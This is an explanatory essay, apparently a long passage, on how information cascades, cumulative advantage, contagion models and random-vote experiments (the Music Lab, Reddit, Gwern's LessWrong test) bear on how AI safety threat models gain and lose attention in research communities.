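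One remedy for information cascades is to keep some early readers from seeing what others think, so that their choices reveal their own evidence. *Information Cascades*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, lists a tool by a user called Marcello that hid each comment's author and vote count. He posted it in March 2009, three days after another user had published an explanation of cascades. Overconfident people can have the same effect without meaning to, because they follow their own opinions when they ought to defer, and those who choose later can learn from their choices.

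Another mismatch is that everyone in the model wants to be right, whereas an upvote on LessWrong officially means that the reader wants to see more of something. The model probably describes research effort better than voting. Joining a research programme is close to a yes-or-no choice, and it is a big enough commitment that people think hard about whether they are right. Colleagues can see who has joined but know only some of the reasons. If information cascades occur in AI safety, they may show up more clearly in what people work on than in karma.

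### LessWrong's attempt to measure cascades

Three days before Marcello's tool came out, a user called Johnicholas explained information cascades, using upvotes and downvotes as his example. Under his assumptions, voters after the second add no new information. A later commenter thought it odd to call this an information cascade, because readers in the example had no reason to believe that a post with 50 points was better than one with ten, so only the karma was cascading.

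Ten years later, two other users, Bird Concept and Ben Pace, spent about ten hours looking for a way to model cascades quantitatively. They understood the basic idea, but they couldn't say how much harm cascades do or how that harm compares with a community's other problems. On 13 March 2019 they posted a main question and several companion questions on LessWrong, with a prize pool of up to $800, partly to help the AI safety and policy communities avoid cascades.

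They described a cascade as people updating on one another's beliefs without sharing the causes of those beliefs. In their example from medicine, researchers wrote hundreds of papers that presented as established fact that a protein called β-amyloid injures muscle in patients with a rare disease. Each paper cited earlier ones, and few researchers went back to the original evidence, which had never been strong.

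In one of the companion questions, *Distribution of info-cascades across fields?*, Bird Concept and Pace (2019) asked where cascades were most common. The question drew only two comments, but one described an "anti-cascade", a possibility that the simple model tends to obscure. In an anti-cascade, people come to regard an idea as false or in bad taste, so they stop discussing it and dismiss any evidence for it because of who collected it. A threat model rejected in this way leaves little trace, since nobody writes posts defending it.

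The main question received 42 comments. One user, whose answer earned $150, argued that cascades were probably not the main problem in forecasting. Researchers had found that pushing a group's average forecast closer to 0 or 100% improved it. This should work when forecasters hold different evidence, because the average understates what they know between them, but not if they have mostly copied each other. Another user replied that newer data suggested the improvement had been a fluke.

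A $200 prize went to someone who pointed out that network scientists had already spent, he guessed, more than 2,000 combined years studying how things spread, and who suggested learning from that work before inventing anything new. He also proposed an experiment in which some forecasters would see altered versions of other people's predictions and be compared with a control group. Bird Concept and Pace had a rough model of the harm in biomedicine and wanted others to extend it to communities like their own. The companion question about the size of the harm received two comments.

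### Cumulative advantage

A post can pull far ahead of its rivals just because high-scoring posts get more readers, even if those readers infer nothing from the score. In this process, called cumulative advantage, what is already popular gains popularity faster. The simplest model of it is the Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya.

An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. You draw a ball without looking, put it back and add another of the same colour, then repeat. The balls stand for the karma of two equally good posts, A and B, which start with one point each. Each reader opens one of the posts, with a probability equal to its share of the points, and upvotes it.

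The first reader is equally likely to choose A or B. If she chooses A, it then has two of the three points, so the second reader has a 2/3 chance of choosing it too. The probability that A leads 3–1 after two readers is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. B has the same probability of leading 3–1, and the remaining 1/3 is the probability of a 2–2 tie.

After 98 readers the posts have 100 points between them, and every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is still equally likely. There is about a 50% chance that one post has at least three times as many points as the other. If the readers had chosen posts by tossing a coin, the chance of this would have been less than one in a million.

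Early readers have most of the influence. The post that gets the first vote has a 75% chance of being ahead in the long run, while the hundredth vote shifts each post's share of the votes by less than one percentage point. The shares settle as votes accumulate, so a post that reaches 80% tends to stay near 80%. If the same two posts started again, they could settle at 30% and 70%. Anyone who saw the steady lead in the site's logs might well mistake it for a consistent preference among readers.

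LessWrong's ranking produces this feedback by keeping high-scoring posts on the list for longer. The score beside the title may add to it by influencing whether people click and how they vote after reading. Something similar happens with free software on CNET, where downloads drop steeply as a program moves down the popularity ranking, according to the review by Bikhchandani and colleagues. The Music Lab experiment tested the feedback directly by letting separate groups download the same songs.

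A head start has a large effect in the urn model. On LessWrong, an established author's post might start with nine points and a newcomer's with one. If the two posts are equally good, the established author can expect 90% of the votes. If instead 60% of the people who open the newcomer's post upvote it, compared with 50% for the established author's, the newcomer's post will eventually catch up. If both posts grow at their average rates, each will have about 530,000 points by then.

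These numbers aren't forecasts for LessWrong, because they depend on attention being exactly proportional to points. If attention grows more slowly than points, an early lead fades and equally good posts end up with equal shares. If it grows faster, one post eventually gets nearly everything. On LessWrong, each extra point adds less time on the list than the one before, which favours equality, but a post that falls off the list loses most of its potential readers at once, which favours the leader. Readers can also upvote both posts, and topic boosts and the recommendation engine don't direct attention by a simple count of points.

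More starting points also reduce the role of luck. If both posts begin with five points instead of one, the chance that one eventually has at least three times the other's votes falls from a half to about a tenth. Luck therefore matters less between two established authors than between two newcomers.

The urn model represents attention but not belief, so it can explain why one threat model is much more widely read than another without implying that anyone found it more convincing.

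### Threshold cascades

Many people hear about a threat model from colleagues and may never see the karma score of the post about it. In 2002 the sociologist Duncan Watts proposed a model of this kind of spread, called a threshold cascade, in which each person adopts an idea once a set share of their contacts has. He assumed that people were linked at random and never gave up the idea after adopting it.

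Suppose a person with k contacts adopts an idea once a share φ of those contacts have adopted it. One adopting contact is then enough if 1/k is at least φ. Watts called people who meet this condition vulnerable, and an idea that starts with one person depends on them to begin spreading.

Whether it keeps going depends on how many vulnerable people each new adopter reaches. Let p_k be the share of people who have k contacts, ρ_k the share of those who are vulnerable, and z the average number of contacts. If you follow a random link, you arrive at someone with k contacts with probability k·p_k / z, because well-connected people are at the end of more links. If that person is vulnerable she adopts the idea, and she has k − 1 other contacts to pass it on to. The idea can spread from a tiny start to a sizeable part of a very large network if the average number of new adopters per link is more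 than one:

Σ k(k − 1) ρ_k p_k / z > 1

In a simple example, 90% of researchers have four contacts, 10% are hubs with 24, and everyone has a threshold of 20%. The average number of contacts is six. One adopter is 25% of an ordinary researcher's contacts, so every ordinary researcher is vulnerable. A hub needs five adopting contacts. The condition gives 4 × 3 × 0.9 / 6 = 1.8, so each new adopter brings in 1.8 more on average, and the idea spreads.

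If every ordinary researcher has two more contacts, one adopter is only a sixth of her circle, or 17%, and can no longer persuade anyone alone. The idea then never spreads beyond the person who thought of it. In this model, extra connections help a new idea spread until each person has too many contacts who haven't adopted it. AI safety is a small field in which many people know each other, so an unusual threat model with a single supporter might struggle for this reason alone.

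Hubs are hard to persuade because one enthusiastic contact is a small part of what they hear. In the first version of the example, a hub adopts the idea only after five of her contacts have. She then reaches about 14 ordinary researchers directly, and all of them adopt it. An ordinary researcher who starts the idea reaches two or three.

Even so, the idea has about a 96% chance of taking off when an ordinary researcher starts it. A hub's early support would make it spread sooner but could hardly make it more likely to succeed. That support matters much more when the condition is only just met and most ideas die out after a few steps. In a receptive network, a famous supporter deserves little credit for an idea's success, because almost anyone could have started it.

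Links in Watts's model run both ways, which suits colleagues in an office better than accounts on X. A person on X may have 100,000 followers but follow only 50 accounts. Her threshold applies to those 50, so ten of them could persuade her, and she would then reach all 100,000. LessWrong's front page differs from both because people who have never met can read the same post there. To check whether AI safety meets the condition for a threshold cascade, somebody would need to find out who talks to whom and how many colleagues it takes to convince each person, which karma doesn't record.

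### Ideas that need one exposure or several

In 2007 the sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy distinguished between simple and complex contagion. In a simple contagion, contact with one source is enough for a person to take up an idea. News usually spreads this way, since people need to hear only once that a lab has released a model. A complex contagion requires contact with several sources. People may want confirmation before they believe a surprising claim, or may not take up an unusual practice until others have made it respectable.

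The number of exposures a person needs before adopting an idea affects which connections are useful. Suppose a large group of researchers is arranged in a circle, and each talks to the two nearest people on either side. If one exposure is enough, an idea that starts with one person travels two places in each direction per round of conversation. If it takes two exposures, one person can't spread the idea, but two neighbours can. The next person along knows both of them and adopts it, which gives the person after her two adopting contacts, and the idea moves one place at a time.

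If one researcher makes a friend on the far side of the circle, a simple contagion starts spreading there too, which saves a lot of time. A complex contagion gains nothing, because the distant friend hears the idea from only one person. The new friendship can even slow it down. If the researcher next to the two originators stops talking to one of them to make time for her distant friend, she hears the idea from only one person and doesn't adopt it. The next person then has only one source as well, so the idea stops on that side of the circle and can reach the people beyond only by going all the way round.

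A link from LessWrong to X is like a distant friendship. It can make thousands of people aware of a threat model, which takes each of them only a moment's attention. Deciding to believe it, or to spend two years working on it, seems more likely to require the influence of several trusted people. If so, attention would spread through the field quickly, while effort would spread much more slowly and mostly within groups whose members know each other well.

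The sources in a complex contagion need not be independent. A forum post, a newsletter and a website from one circle of colleagues still count as three exposures.

The two kinds of contagion are difficult to tell apart in practice. A researcher who adopts an idea after hearing it from a third colleague may have needed to hear it from all three. Or she may have needed only one good explanation, which the third colleague was the first to give. A record of when she heard the idea and when she adopted it would look the same in either case.

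### Broadcast and person-to-person spread

Two threat models with equally large audiences may have reached them by different routes. One might have gone to everybody at once in a newsletter, while the other passed from colleague to colleague. In 2016, Sharad Goel and colleagues, including Watts, proposed a measure of this difference called structural virality. They drew an item's path as a tree, with each person joined to whoever passed it on to them, and took the average number of steps between every pair of people in the tree.

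If one person sends a post directly to 100 others, any two recipients are two steps apart, and the average distance between all pairs of the 101 people is 1.98 steps. If each person instead passes it on to just one other until 101 people have seen it, they form a chain and the average is 34 steps. Most real cases should fall in between, with a few large broadcasts and some sharing by the people who received them.

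Everyone who opens a LessWrong curation email gets a single exposure to an idea from the same source. That is ideal for a simple contagion, where one exposure can be enough. It seems much less suitable for an idea that people adopt only after hearing it from several colleagues, unless the email also starts conversations. If two researchers in the same office read the email and discuss it, each may find that the other takes the idea seriously, which gives both of them a second source. The email's effect on belief and effort may therefore depend on how many of its readers already know each other.

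A forum post's score doesn't show how its readers found it. X provides more data because reposts are public, but a repost links to the original message, not to the account where the user saw it. Researchers have to infer the path from who follows whom and who posted first, and they miss people who heard about the idea in person.

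## Models of how an idea is abandoned

Researchers sometimes drop a threat model because they find out it is wrong. They may also drop it because a minor setback made everyone reconsider at once, because a newer topic took up their time, or because a few unlucky early results discouraged them. Models of copying, attention and communication show how each of these can happen quickly, even when everyone behaves sensibly.

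### How little it takes to break a cascade

In the cascade described earlier, private opinions are right 70% of the time and everyone follows Amir and Beth. The odds that the idea is worth working on therefore stay at about three to one, however many people join.

Suppose Hana is the 101st to decide, and her own opinion is unfavourable. It cancels out Amir's favourable one, so the only evidence left is Beth's choice. Beth might have decided by coin toss, so she had an 85% chance of following Amir if the idea is worth working on and a 65% chance if it isn't. Her choice therefore multiplies the odds that the idea is worth working on by only 0.85/0.65, or about 1.31, and Hana has no other reason to follow the crowd.

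Now somebody publishes an experiment that counts slightly against the idea. The strength of such evidence is its likelihood ratio, which here means how many times more probable the result is if the idea is not worth working on than if it is. If the ratio is L, Hana's odds become:

(7/3) × 1.31 × (3/7) / L = 1.31 / L

They fall below one as soon as L exceeds 1.31, and Hana then goes by her own opinion. A single private opinion has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, so the experiment can be much weaker evidence than one researcher's judgement. A test that is right 57% of the time is enough. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved in 1992 that public evidence this weak can end a cascade even after millions of people have joined it.

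Once Hana relies on her own opinion, other people can learn from her choice again. If she joins, the old cascade resumes. If she and the next researcher both decline, a new cascade starts against the idea. Across all possible orders of opinion, one mildly discouraging experiment leads newcomers to reject a bad idea 62% of the time and a good one 11% of the time. The model lets each person choose only once, but researchers who joined earlier because of the crowd have the same reason to leave.

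A belief that rests on many independent judgements is much sturdier. Suppose 20 researchers write down their opinions before seeing anyone else's, and 14 are favourable. The six unfavourable opinions cancel six favourable ones, and the remaining eight give odds of (7/3)^8, or about 880 to one, in favour of the idea. A new researcher with an unfavourable opinion would need contrary evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 380, equivalent to seven private opinions, before they had reason to trust their own opinion over the group's.

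If 20 researchers judge a question independently and each is right 70% of the time, about six will dissent, and all 20 will hardly ever agree. In a cascade, where later people follow earlier ones, nobody dissents after the first few. Unanimity on a hard question may therefore be a sign that support is fragile.

Fragility can be useful because it lets a crowd correct its mistakes. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated what happens when private opinions are right 75% of the time and equally reliable public evidence occasionally appears. With no public evidence, the crowd is in the correct cascade 81% of the time by the thousandth person. An average of one piece of evidence per thousand people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

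A cascade can also break because people suspect that circumstances have changed. AI systems develop quickly, so a threat model that deserved attention two years ago may not deserve it now. In the 70% example, people return to their own opinions if they think there is slightly more than a 10.5% chance that the right answer has flipped. The crowd then ends up rejecting the idea about 27% of the time. Most of these rejections are correct, partly because the original cascade had a one-in-four chance of being wrong. In their later review, Bikhchandani and colleagues call such volatile swings "fads".

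Their 1992 paper gives a possible example from a village in New Mexico. None of the village's 84 maize growers used a new hybrid seed in 1945, but 60% did in 1947 because it yielded three times as much as the old one. In 1949 only 3% did, because the villagers had decided that the hybrid tasted worse. But eating the crop gave the growers strong evidence about its taste, so they might have abandoned it just as quickly if each had originally chosen it independently.

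Real cascades may be harder to break than the model suggests, because people who mistake followers for independent judges will disregard a weak experiment. Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2008) designed a laboratory test in which well-informed people watched a poorly informed group make predictions one after another. In theory, the well-informed people should always have trusted their own information. The philosopher Kevin Zollman, who reviewed this kind of research in *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), reports that stronger private information did not always break a cascade, and that people gave too much weight to statements made late in one.

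The arithmetic also assumes that researchers drop an idea once it is more likely wrong than right. Someone who would work on a catastrophe with a 5% chance has a far lower threshold. If everyone used a 5% threshold, even researchers with unfavourable opinions would join from the start, because they would still give the idea a 30% chance. Public evidence would then need a likelihood ratio of about eight, rather than 1.31, to make any of them leave.

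### Crowded out by newer ideas

A threat model can fade without anyone changing their mind about it. In 2012 Lilian Weng and colleagues proposed a model in which ideas compete for limited attention. Each user of a social network has a screen, which shows recent posts from the people she follows, and a memory of her own posts. She either posts something new or repeats an idea from her screen or memory. Posts disappear after a set time, and competition is fiercer when that time is shorter.

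All ideas in the model are equally good. *Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (2019) summarizes the work and explains that limited attention and social network structure are together enough to produce very large differences in how popular ideas become and how long they last.

Gleeson, Ward, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2013), in *Competition-induced criticality in a model of meme popularity*, simplified the model so that each screen holds only one item, which the next post replaces. The effect of competition is then easy to calculate. Suppose everyone follows ten people, has ten followers and posts equally often. You receive ten posts for every one you send, so on average you pass on an idea a tenth of a time before another replaces it. When you do pass it on, it reaches ten screens:

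1/10 × 10 = 1

Each copy of an idea therefore produces one more on average, or slightly fewer if people sometimes post new ideas instead of repeating old ones. When the average is one, an idea has no tendency to grow or shrink, and its fate depends on luck. In a large network where new ideas are rare, about 39% of ideas are never repeated, while about 2% appear in at least 1,000 posts.

If everyone followed 20 people instead of 10, each post about an idea would reach twice as many people but stay on their screens for half as long. The idea's average reach would stay the same, but it would rise and fall faster.

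Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019) found a similar acceleration in real data. Popular hashtags on Twitter rose and fell more steeply in 2016 than in 2013, and books and cinema ticket sales showed comparable trends over longer periods. In their model, a topic grows as people imitate each other and declines as they tire of it and other topics compete for their time. When people produce and consume content faster, both the rise and the fall become steeper. They did not find the same acceleration in scientific papers or Wikipedia, so it is unclear whether a forum for discussing technical research would show it.

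Two other studies are consistent with this. *Competition Dynamics in the Meme Ecosystem* (2021) reports that memes had shorter lives as people created more of them. *Novelty and Collective Attention* (2007) uses a single factor for lost novelty to describe how attention faded among a million users and thousands of news stories. How fast it faded depended on the medium. Neither study was about arguments that readers might spend weeks checking, and a research question can hold people's interest much longer than a joke.

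An idea is displaced when people turn their attention to something else, and refuted when evidence gives them good reason to think it false. LessWrong's ranking formula displaces almost every post within a day or two, whether or not anyone has found a flaw in it. A researcher who stops discussing a displaced threat model may still believe it, and may return to it after a relevant accident without hearing a new argument.

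A refuted idea can also stay popular. Zollman's review describes a model by LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor in which people pass on a correction only if they had already taken up the false claim. Fewer people can therefore pass on the correction, so it doesn't spread as far as the claim. On a forum, a researcher who never read a threat model has little reason to read a rebuttal of it, but may later hear the idea from a colleague who also missed the rebuttal.

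### Giving up after unlucky results

Sharing evidence doesn't always stop a field from dropping a good idea. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives an example with four medical researchers who know an old treatment well and are unsure whether a new one is better. They put the probability that it is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment she thinks best, so only the last two try the new one.

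The new treatment is better, but C and D both get mildly discouraging results. Each result had a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so the chance of getting both was 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. When all four researchers share their results, the probabilities they assign to the new treatment being better fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. None of them now thinks it is better, so they all work on the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new treatment from that work, so they never discover their mistake.

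If D had not heard about C's result, she would still have given the new treatment a 56% chance of being better. She would have run another experiment, which might have corrected the mistake.

Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Researchers start with random beliefs, repeatedly try whichever method they think is better, and update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to. A run ends when everybody has settled on the old method or everybody is more than 99.99% sure of the new one.

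He compared a ring, where each researcher hears from two neighbours, with a wheel, which is a ring with one member linked to everyone, and a complete network, where all researchers hear from each other. When the new method was better, researchers in the ring found this out most often and those in the complete network least often. But when those in the complete network did find out, they did so much faster.

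Dense networks were less accurate because unlucky results reached everyone at once. After a round of disappointing results, about four times as many people changed method in a complete six-person network as in the most reliable one. When only one person was still using the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round. Among six-person networks, density (the share of possible links that existed) predicted accuracy better than any other common measure. Inequality in people's number of links did not predict accuracy, so having a hub was not the main problem.

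A later paper by Zollman (2009) used research on stomach ulcers to motivate the model. In the 1950s a large study failed to find bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. They returned to it only in the 1980s, when it turned out to be largely right. Critics have since disputed that heavy communication was to blame and argued that other historical examples may be hard to find.

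*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of parameter values. Zollman's later simulations compared a method that worked 50% of the time with one that worked 50.1% of the time. In groups of ten who each made 1,000 trials per round, raising the better method's success rate to 51% cut the ring's advantage to less than two percentage points, and raising it to 52.5% eliminated the advantage.

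Larger groups also did well regardless of how they communicated. With 100 people and a success rate of 50.1%, the complete network found the better method 99.1% of the time and the ring found it every time. The complete network took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that sparse communication helps only when a problem is hard, the group is small and each round brings little data, and that otherwise it just slows people down.

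AI safety may fall within that narrow range. Often only a few researchers work on a threat model, and experiments on today's systems may reveal little about future ones. There is also some evidence from biomedicine, where *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) reports that findings about drugs and genes replicated less often when they came from centralised groups of collaborators, which tended to use the same methods and draw on the same earlier papers. The comparison doesn't prove that the connections caused the failures to replicate, and it concerns accepted claims rather than abandoned ideas.

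AI safety also fits Zollman's model badly because people in the field often work on dangers they consider unlikely, whereas his researchers never try a method they think is probably worse. Rosenstock and colleagues describe a related model in which researchers sometimes explore an option they don't favour. When they do this often enough, dense networks do better than sparse ones. A few stubborn researchers, or a funder willing to support unfashionable work, might therefore keep a threat model from being abandoned without anyone having to share less information.

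### Telling the causes apart

A graph of posts or papers about a threat model could show the same steep fall in every case. Other records may distinguish them.

| What to look for | Broken cascade | Displacement | Exploration that ended early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the fall | One weak piece of public evidence against the idea | A surge of interest in another topic | Discouraging results that most researchers saw |
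| Private belief | Many supporters already had doubts | Little change | Falls across the group as results arrive |
| Research afterwards | People disagree again, and work may resume | Work resumes when the topic returns to the news | Hardly anyone runs new tests |

Displacement is the easiest to recognise if researchers have surveyed the same people before and after, because the probabilities those people give should have hardly changed. Without a survey, a long silence with no published rebuttal is a useful clue, although people may have exchanged objections in private.

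A broken cascade is harder to tell from exploration that ended early, because both happen after contrary evidence appears. Knowing what researchers relied on before they abandoned the idea would help separate the two. If most joined because of who else had joined, a cascade is more likely. If they had read the experiments and revised their views after each one, Zollman's model fits better. Finding a group that never heard the discouraging results would also help. In Zollman's model, that group should keep testing the idea, and its later results could show whether the others gave up too soon.

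A fast and nearly unanimous retreat can also be the right response. Suppose a certain behaviour has a 95% chance of appearing in a well-designed test if a threat model is right, and a 10% chance if it is wrong. If the behaviour doesn't appear, the likelihood ratio against the threat model is 0.90/0.05, or 18. Odds of three to one in its favour become about one to six, a probability of 14%. Even someone with a favourable private opinion should now give it only about 28%, so everyone has good reason to become sceptical at once. The 20 researchers with independent opinions, however, would still have odds of about 49 to one in favour, and it would be a mistake for them to give up.

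Abandoning an idea quickly is an advantage when the idea is wrong. In Zollman's simulations, if the old method is better, every network eventually abandons the new one, and how soon depends on how well connected the network is. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) warns that arrangements for keeping researchers working on several theories can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful one. But a threat model with a 14% chance of being right may still deserve a few people's time after most of the field has sensibly moved on.

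## Controlled experiments on early votes and rankings

Models of copying and cumulative advantage assume that people respond to earlier choices, but they can't measure how strongly. Researchers can measure this by randomly changing what people learn about earlier choices. They have run such experiments with coloured balls, pop songs and comments on news sites and, on a much smaller scale, with posts on LessWrong.

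### Cascades in the laboratory

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt turned the cascade model into a game. They secretly chose one of two urns. One held two light balls and a dark one, and the other held two dark balls and a light one. Players took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back and publicly guessing which urn it came from, so later players knew the earlier guesses but had seen only their own ball. Players earned money for guessing correctly.

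If the first two players guess the light urn, a third who draws a dark ball is in the same position as Carla in the earlier example and should also guess light. In most rounds where early guesses agreed like this, later players made the same guess, which was sometimes wrong.

Real people with money at stake can therefore fall into a cascade. But they were playing under almost exactly the conditions the theory assumes. They knew how reliable each ball was, had only two options and couldn't discuss their reasons. Forum readers seldom know how reliable the earlier voters are.

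### The Music Lab

Nobody can rerun LessWrong's history to check whether its most popular posts would be popular again. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem by running the same music market several times. Their 14,341 participants, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

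Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the rest among eight "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero.

The first experiment showed the songs in a grid and shuffled them for each visitor. The second listed them in a single column, with the most downloaded songs first in the eight worlds. The figures below are from a reanalysis, *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012). Inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 when one song gets nearly all of them. The last column gives the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two groups of visitors.

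| What visitors saw | Inequality | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, no counts | 0.25 | 0.5 percentage points |
| Grid with counts | 0.35 | 0.8 percentage points |
| Column in random order, no counts | 0.20 | 0.4 percentage points |
| Column ranked by downloads, with counts | 0.51 | 1.3 percentage points |

The average song got about 2.1% of the downloads, so a difference of 1.3 percentage points is large. Showing download counts made success more unequal and harder to predict, and ranking the songs by popularity seems to have increased both effects. The change from a grid to a column may also have contributed.

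Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among visitors who saw no download counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could end up almost anywhere. This measure of quality reflects taste, so the equivalent for a threat model would be how much readers like it when they don't know what others think, and they might like one that is wrong.

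Krumme and colleagues split each download into two decisions, whether to listen to a song and whether to download it after listening. They argue that the counts affected only the first, so a popular song attracted more listeners but each listener was no more likely to download it. Part of their evidence is weak because it came from visitors who saw no counts. Among these visitors, the songs clicked on most were not especially likely to be downloaded after listening. A simulation in which the counts influenced only what people listened to gives better support, because it came close to the inequality and unpredictability of the real worlds.

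The simulation was a version of the Pólya urn in which an appealing title gives a song a head start. It matched the results only when the head start was 4.5 times as large in the grid as in the ranked column. Early downloads therefore mattered sooner where the site ranked the songs.

Krumme and colleagues also ran the simulation for 100,000 listens per world, compared with about 2,500 in the experiment. Downloads rose from 39 to 51 per 100 listens, which suggests that better songs were getting more of the attention. But the longer run did not undo the effects of early luck. Two worlds that showed counts still differed by 0.8 points on the average song, while the difference almost disappeared between worlds without counts.

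In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity chart. Most songs then became as popular or obscure as the false chart had made them appear, although the very best eventually recovered. A good threat model with an unlucky start might recover in the same way, but an unpopular post soon drops off LessWrong's front page, whereas every visitor to the experiment could still see all 48 songs.

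### Random first votes

Unlike a download, which is a private choice, a vote publicly judges somebody's work. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested whether earlier votes affect that judgement. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments on an unnamed news site one upvote, one downvote or no vote.

An upvote on a comment made the first person to view it 32% more likely to upvote it too, and the comment's final score was 25% higher on average. The effect varied by topic and by whether people were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies.

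Random downvotes led some readers to add their own, but others upvoted the comment, apparently to correct an unfair score, and the two responses cancelled out. By contrast, *Meta*, a LessWrong post about what the study might mean for karma, noted that readers were no more likely than usual to downvote a comment that had received a random upvote.

The site listed comments by time, so the extra upvotes can't have come from a better position on the page. Taylor (2013), in the *Science* paper on social influence bias, reports little evidence that a positive score attracted a different, more cheerful group of voters, and concludes that changed opinions explain at least part of the effect. In the Music Lab the crowd seems to have influenced only what people tried, but here it also influenced how they rated what they had read. Still, someone who upvotes a comment because others did may not believe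 it any more than before.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes a similar experiment on Reddit, where votes also determine how prominent an item is. Between September 2013 and January 2014, the researchers' software picked a new post every two minutes and randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing. A separate program did the same with comments. The votes arrived after a random delay of up to an hour, and the researchers recorded the scores four days later, leaving out their own vote. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) had already reported the results for posts, so the two papers describe the same experiment on posts.

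| Items | Order on the page | Random upvote | Random downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on the news site | By time | Final score 25% higher | No clear change |
| Posts on Reddit | By votes | Final score 11% higher | Final score 5% lower |
| Comments on Reddit | By votes | No clear change in the average | Final score 37% lower |

The results for Reddit posts are the most relevant to LessWrong's front page and are based on 93,019 posts. The exact percentages are uncertain because a few very high scores dominate the averages, but tests that don't depend on averages also showed clear effects from both upvotes and downvotes. An upvoted post was 25% more likely than an untouched one to reach 2,000 points. Downvoted posts did worse on average but were just as likely as untouched ones to reach the very top.

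The comment results are harder to trust. The program was supposed to assign the three treatments equally often, which would have put about 32,160 comments in each group. Instead, 35,704 comments got an upvote and only 28,952 got nothing, a gap far too large to be due to chance. If some kinds of comment were more likely to go missing from one group than another, the groups were no longer comparable.

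Even so, a downvote might plausibly do more harm on Reddit than on the news site. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, so in a long thread one downvote may be enough to hide a comment from readers who could have corrected its score. Glenski and Weninger also attribute the upvote's effect on posts to greater visibility. They are probably right, but each vote changed both the post's displayed score and its position, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

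Most Reddit posts finished with two points or fewer whatever the researchers did, and the votes made the most difference among posts that were already doing well. The simple urn model overstates the effect of an early vote. A Reddit post starts with one point, so an immediate upvote doubles its score. If attention were exactly proportional to points, as the model assumes, the upvote would also roughly double the post's expected final score, but the actual increase was about 11%.

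The timing of the vote mattered less than Glenski and Weninger expected. An upvote or downvote cast on a post after an hour had much the same effect as one cast immediately. The effect of an upvote on a comment faded as the delay grew and was no longer clear after an hour.

People are bad at judging how much other people's votes influence their own. In a survey that Glenski and Weninger describe, Reddit users thought the effect was small. If LessWrong users said the same, it would be only weak evidence that they were right.

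Changing the order of a list can reduce the influence of early votes. Glenski and Weninger describe an experiment by Kristina Lerman and Tad Hogg in which people read and rated posts in several orders. A random order gave the least biased ratings but showed people many posts they found dull. Ordering by popularity gave inconsistent results because small early differences grew.

### Tests on LessWrong

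Gwern's *LW anchoring experiment* describes an informal test that began with a chat room conversation in February 2012. A user had noticed that the first comment on high-scoring LessWrong posts often began with "Upvoted", and suspected that these comments caused more upvotes. Someone else pointed out that a good post could produce both the comment and the score.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, set up a second account. Whenever he published a post, he tossed a coin to decide whether the account would comment "Upvoted" or "Downvoted", followed by a stock reason such as "very interesting" or "not very interesting". The account didn't vote. He recorded each post's karma after 30 days. He also invited other frequent authors to join in. He had planned to continue for a year but lost interest by September, when he had data on 17 posts.

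The eight posts that received praise averaged 44 points, and the nine that received criticism averaged 21. Gwern estimated the effect at 0.77 standard deviations, which is medium to large by the standards of psychology. But the plausible range ran from −0.33 to 1.86, so he couldn't rule out that praise did nothing or lowered scores. The average for the praised posts falls to 33 without one 120-point post by Scott Alexander, who wrote on LessWrong as Yvain.

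The estimate also assumed that karma followed a normal distribution, which it clearly didn't. A test without that assumption gave a p-value of 0.11, meaning that a difference this large would turn up about 11% of the time if the comments had no effect. Leaving out Alexander's post raised it to 0.20. Gwern also tried a Poisson model, a standard method for counts, and got a much stronger result. That result is unreliable because a Poisson model assumes that the variance of the scores equals their mean, and among the criticised posts the variance was nearly seven times the mean.

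An experiment would need about 27 posts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.77 standard deviations, and Gwern had about a third that many. He also had no posts without a planted comment, so it is impossible to tell whether praise raised scores or criticism lowered them. LessWrong's users downvoted the empty criticism to about −6 on average but left the empty praise near zero. Readers of the news site had also pushed back against a baseless negative signal.

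In the other LessWrong test, which was about ranking, the site's team randomly assigned some readers in 2024 to see posts chosen by its new recommendation engine. *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* reports that these readers' click-through rate, the share of displayed posts they opened, was 20 to 30% higher than the control group's. If the usual rate was about 4%, as it was in one of the team's later checks, that is roughly one extra click for every 100 posts shown.

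The engine had achieved this mostly by recommending posts with clickbait titles, such as "If you weren't such an idiot...". At first it also kept showing people the same few items from the top of its list. The developers made it rotate its choices and then imposed the quotas by post age. Click-through fell, but they accepted the drop because they didn't want the site to drift towards clickbait.

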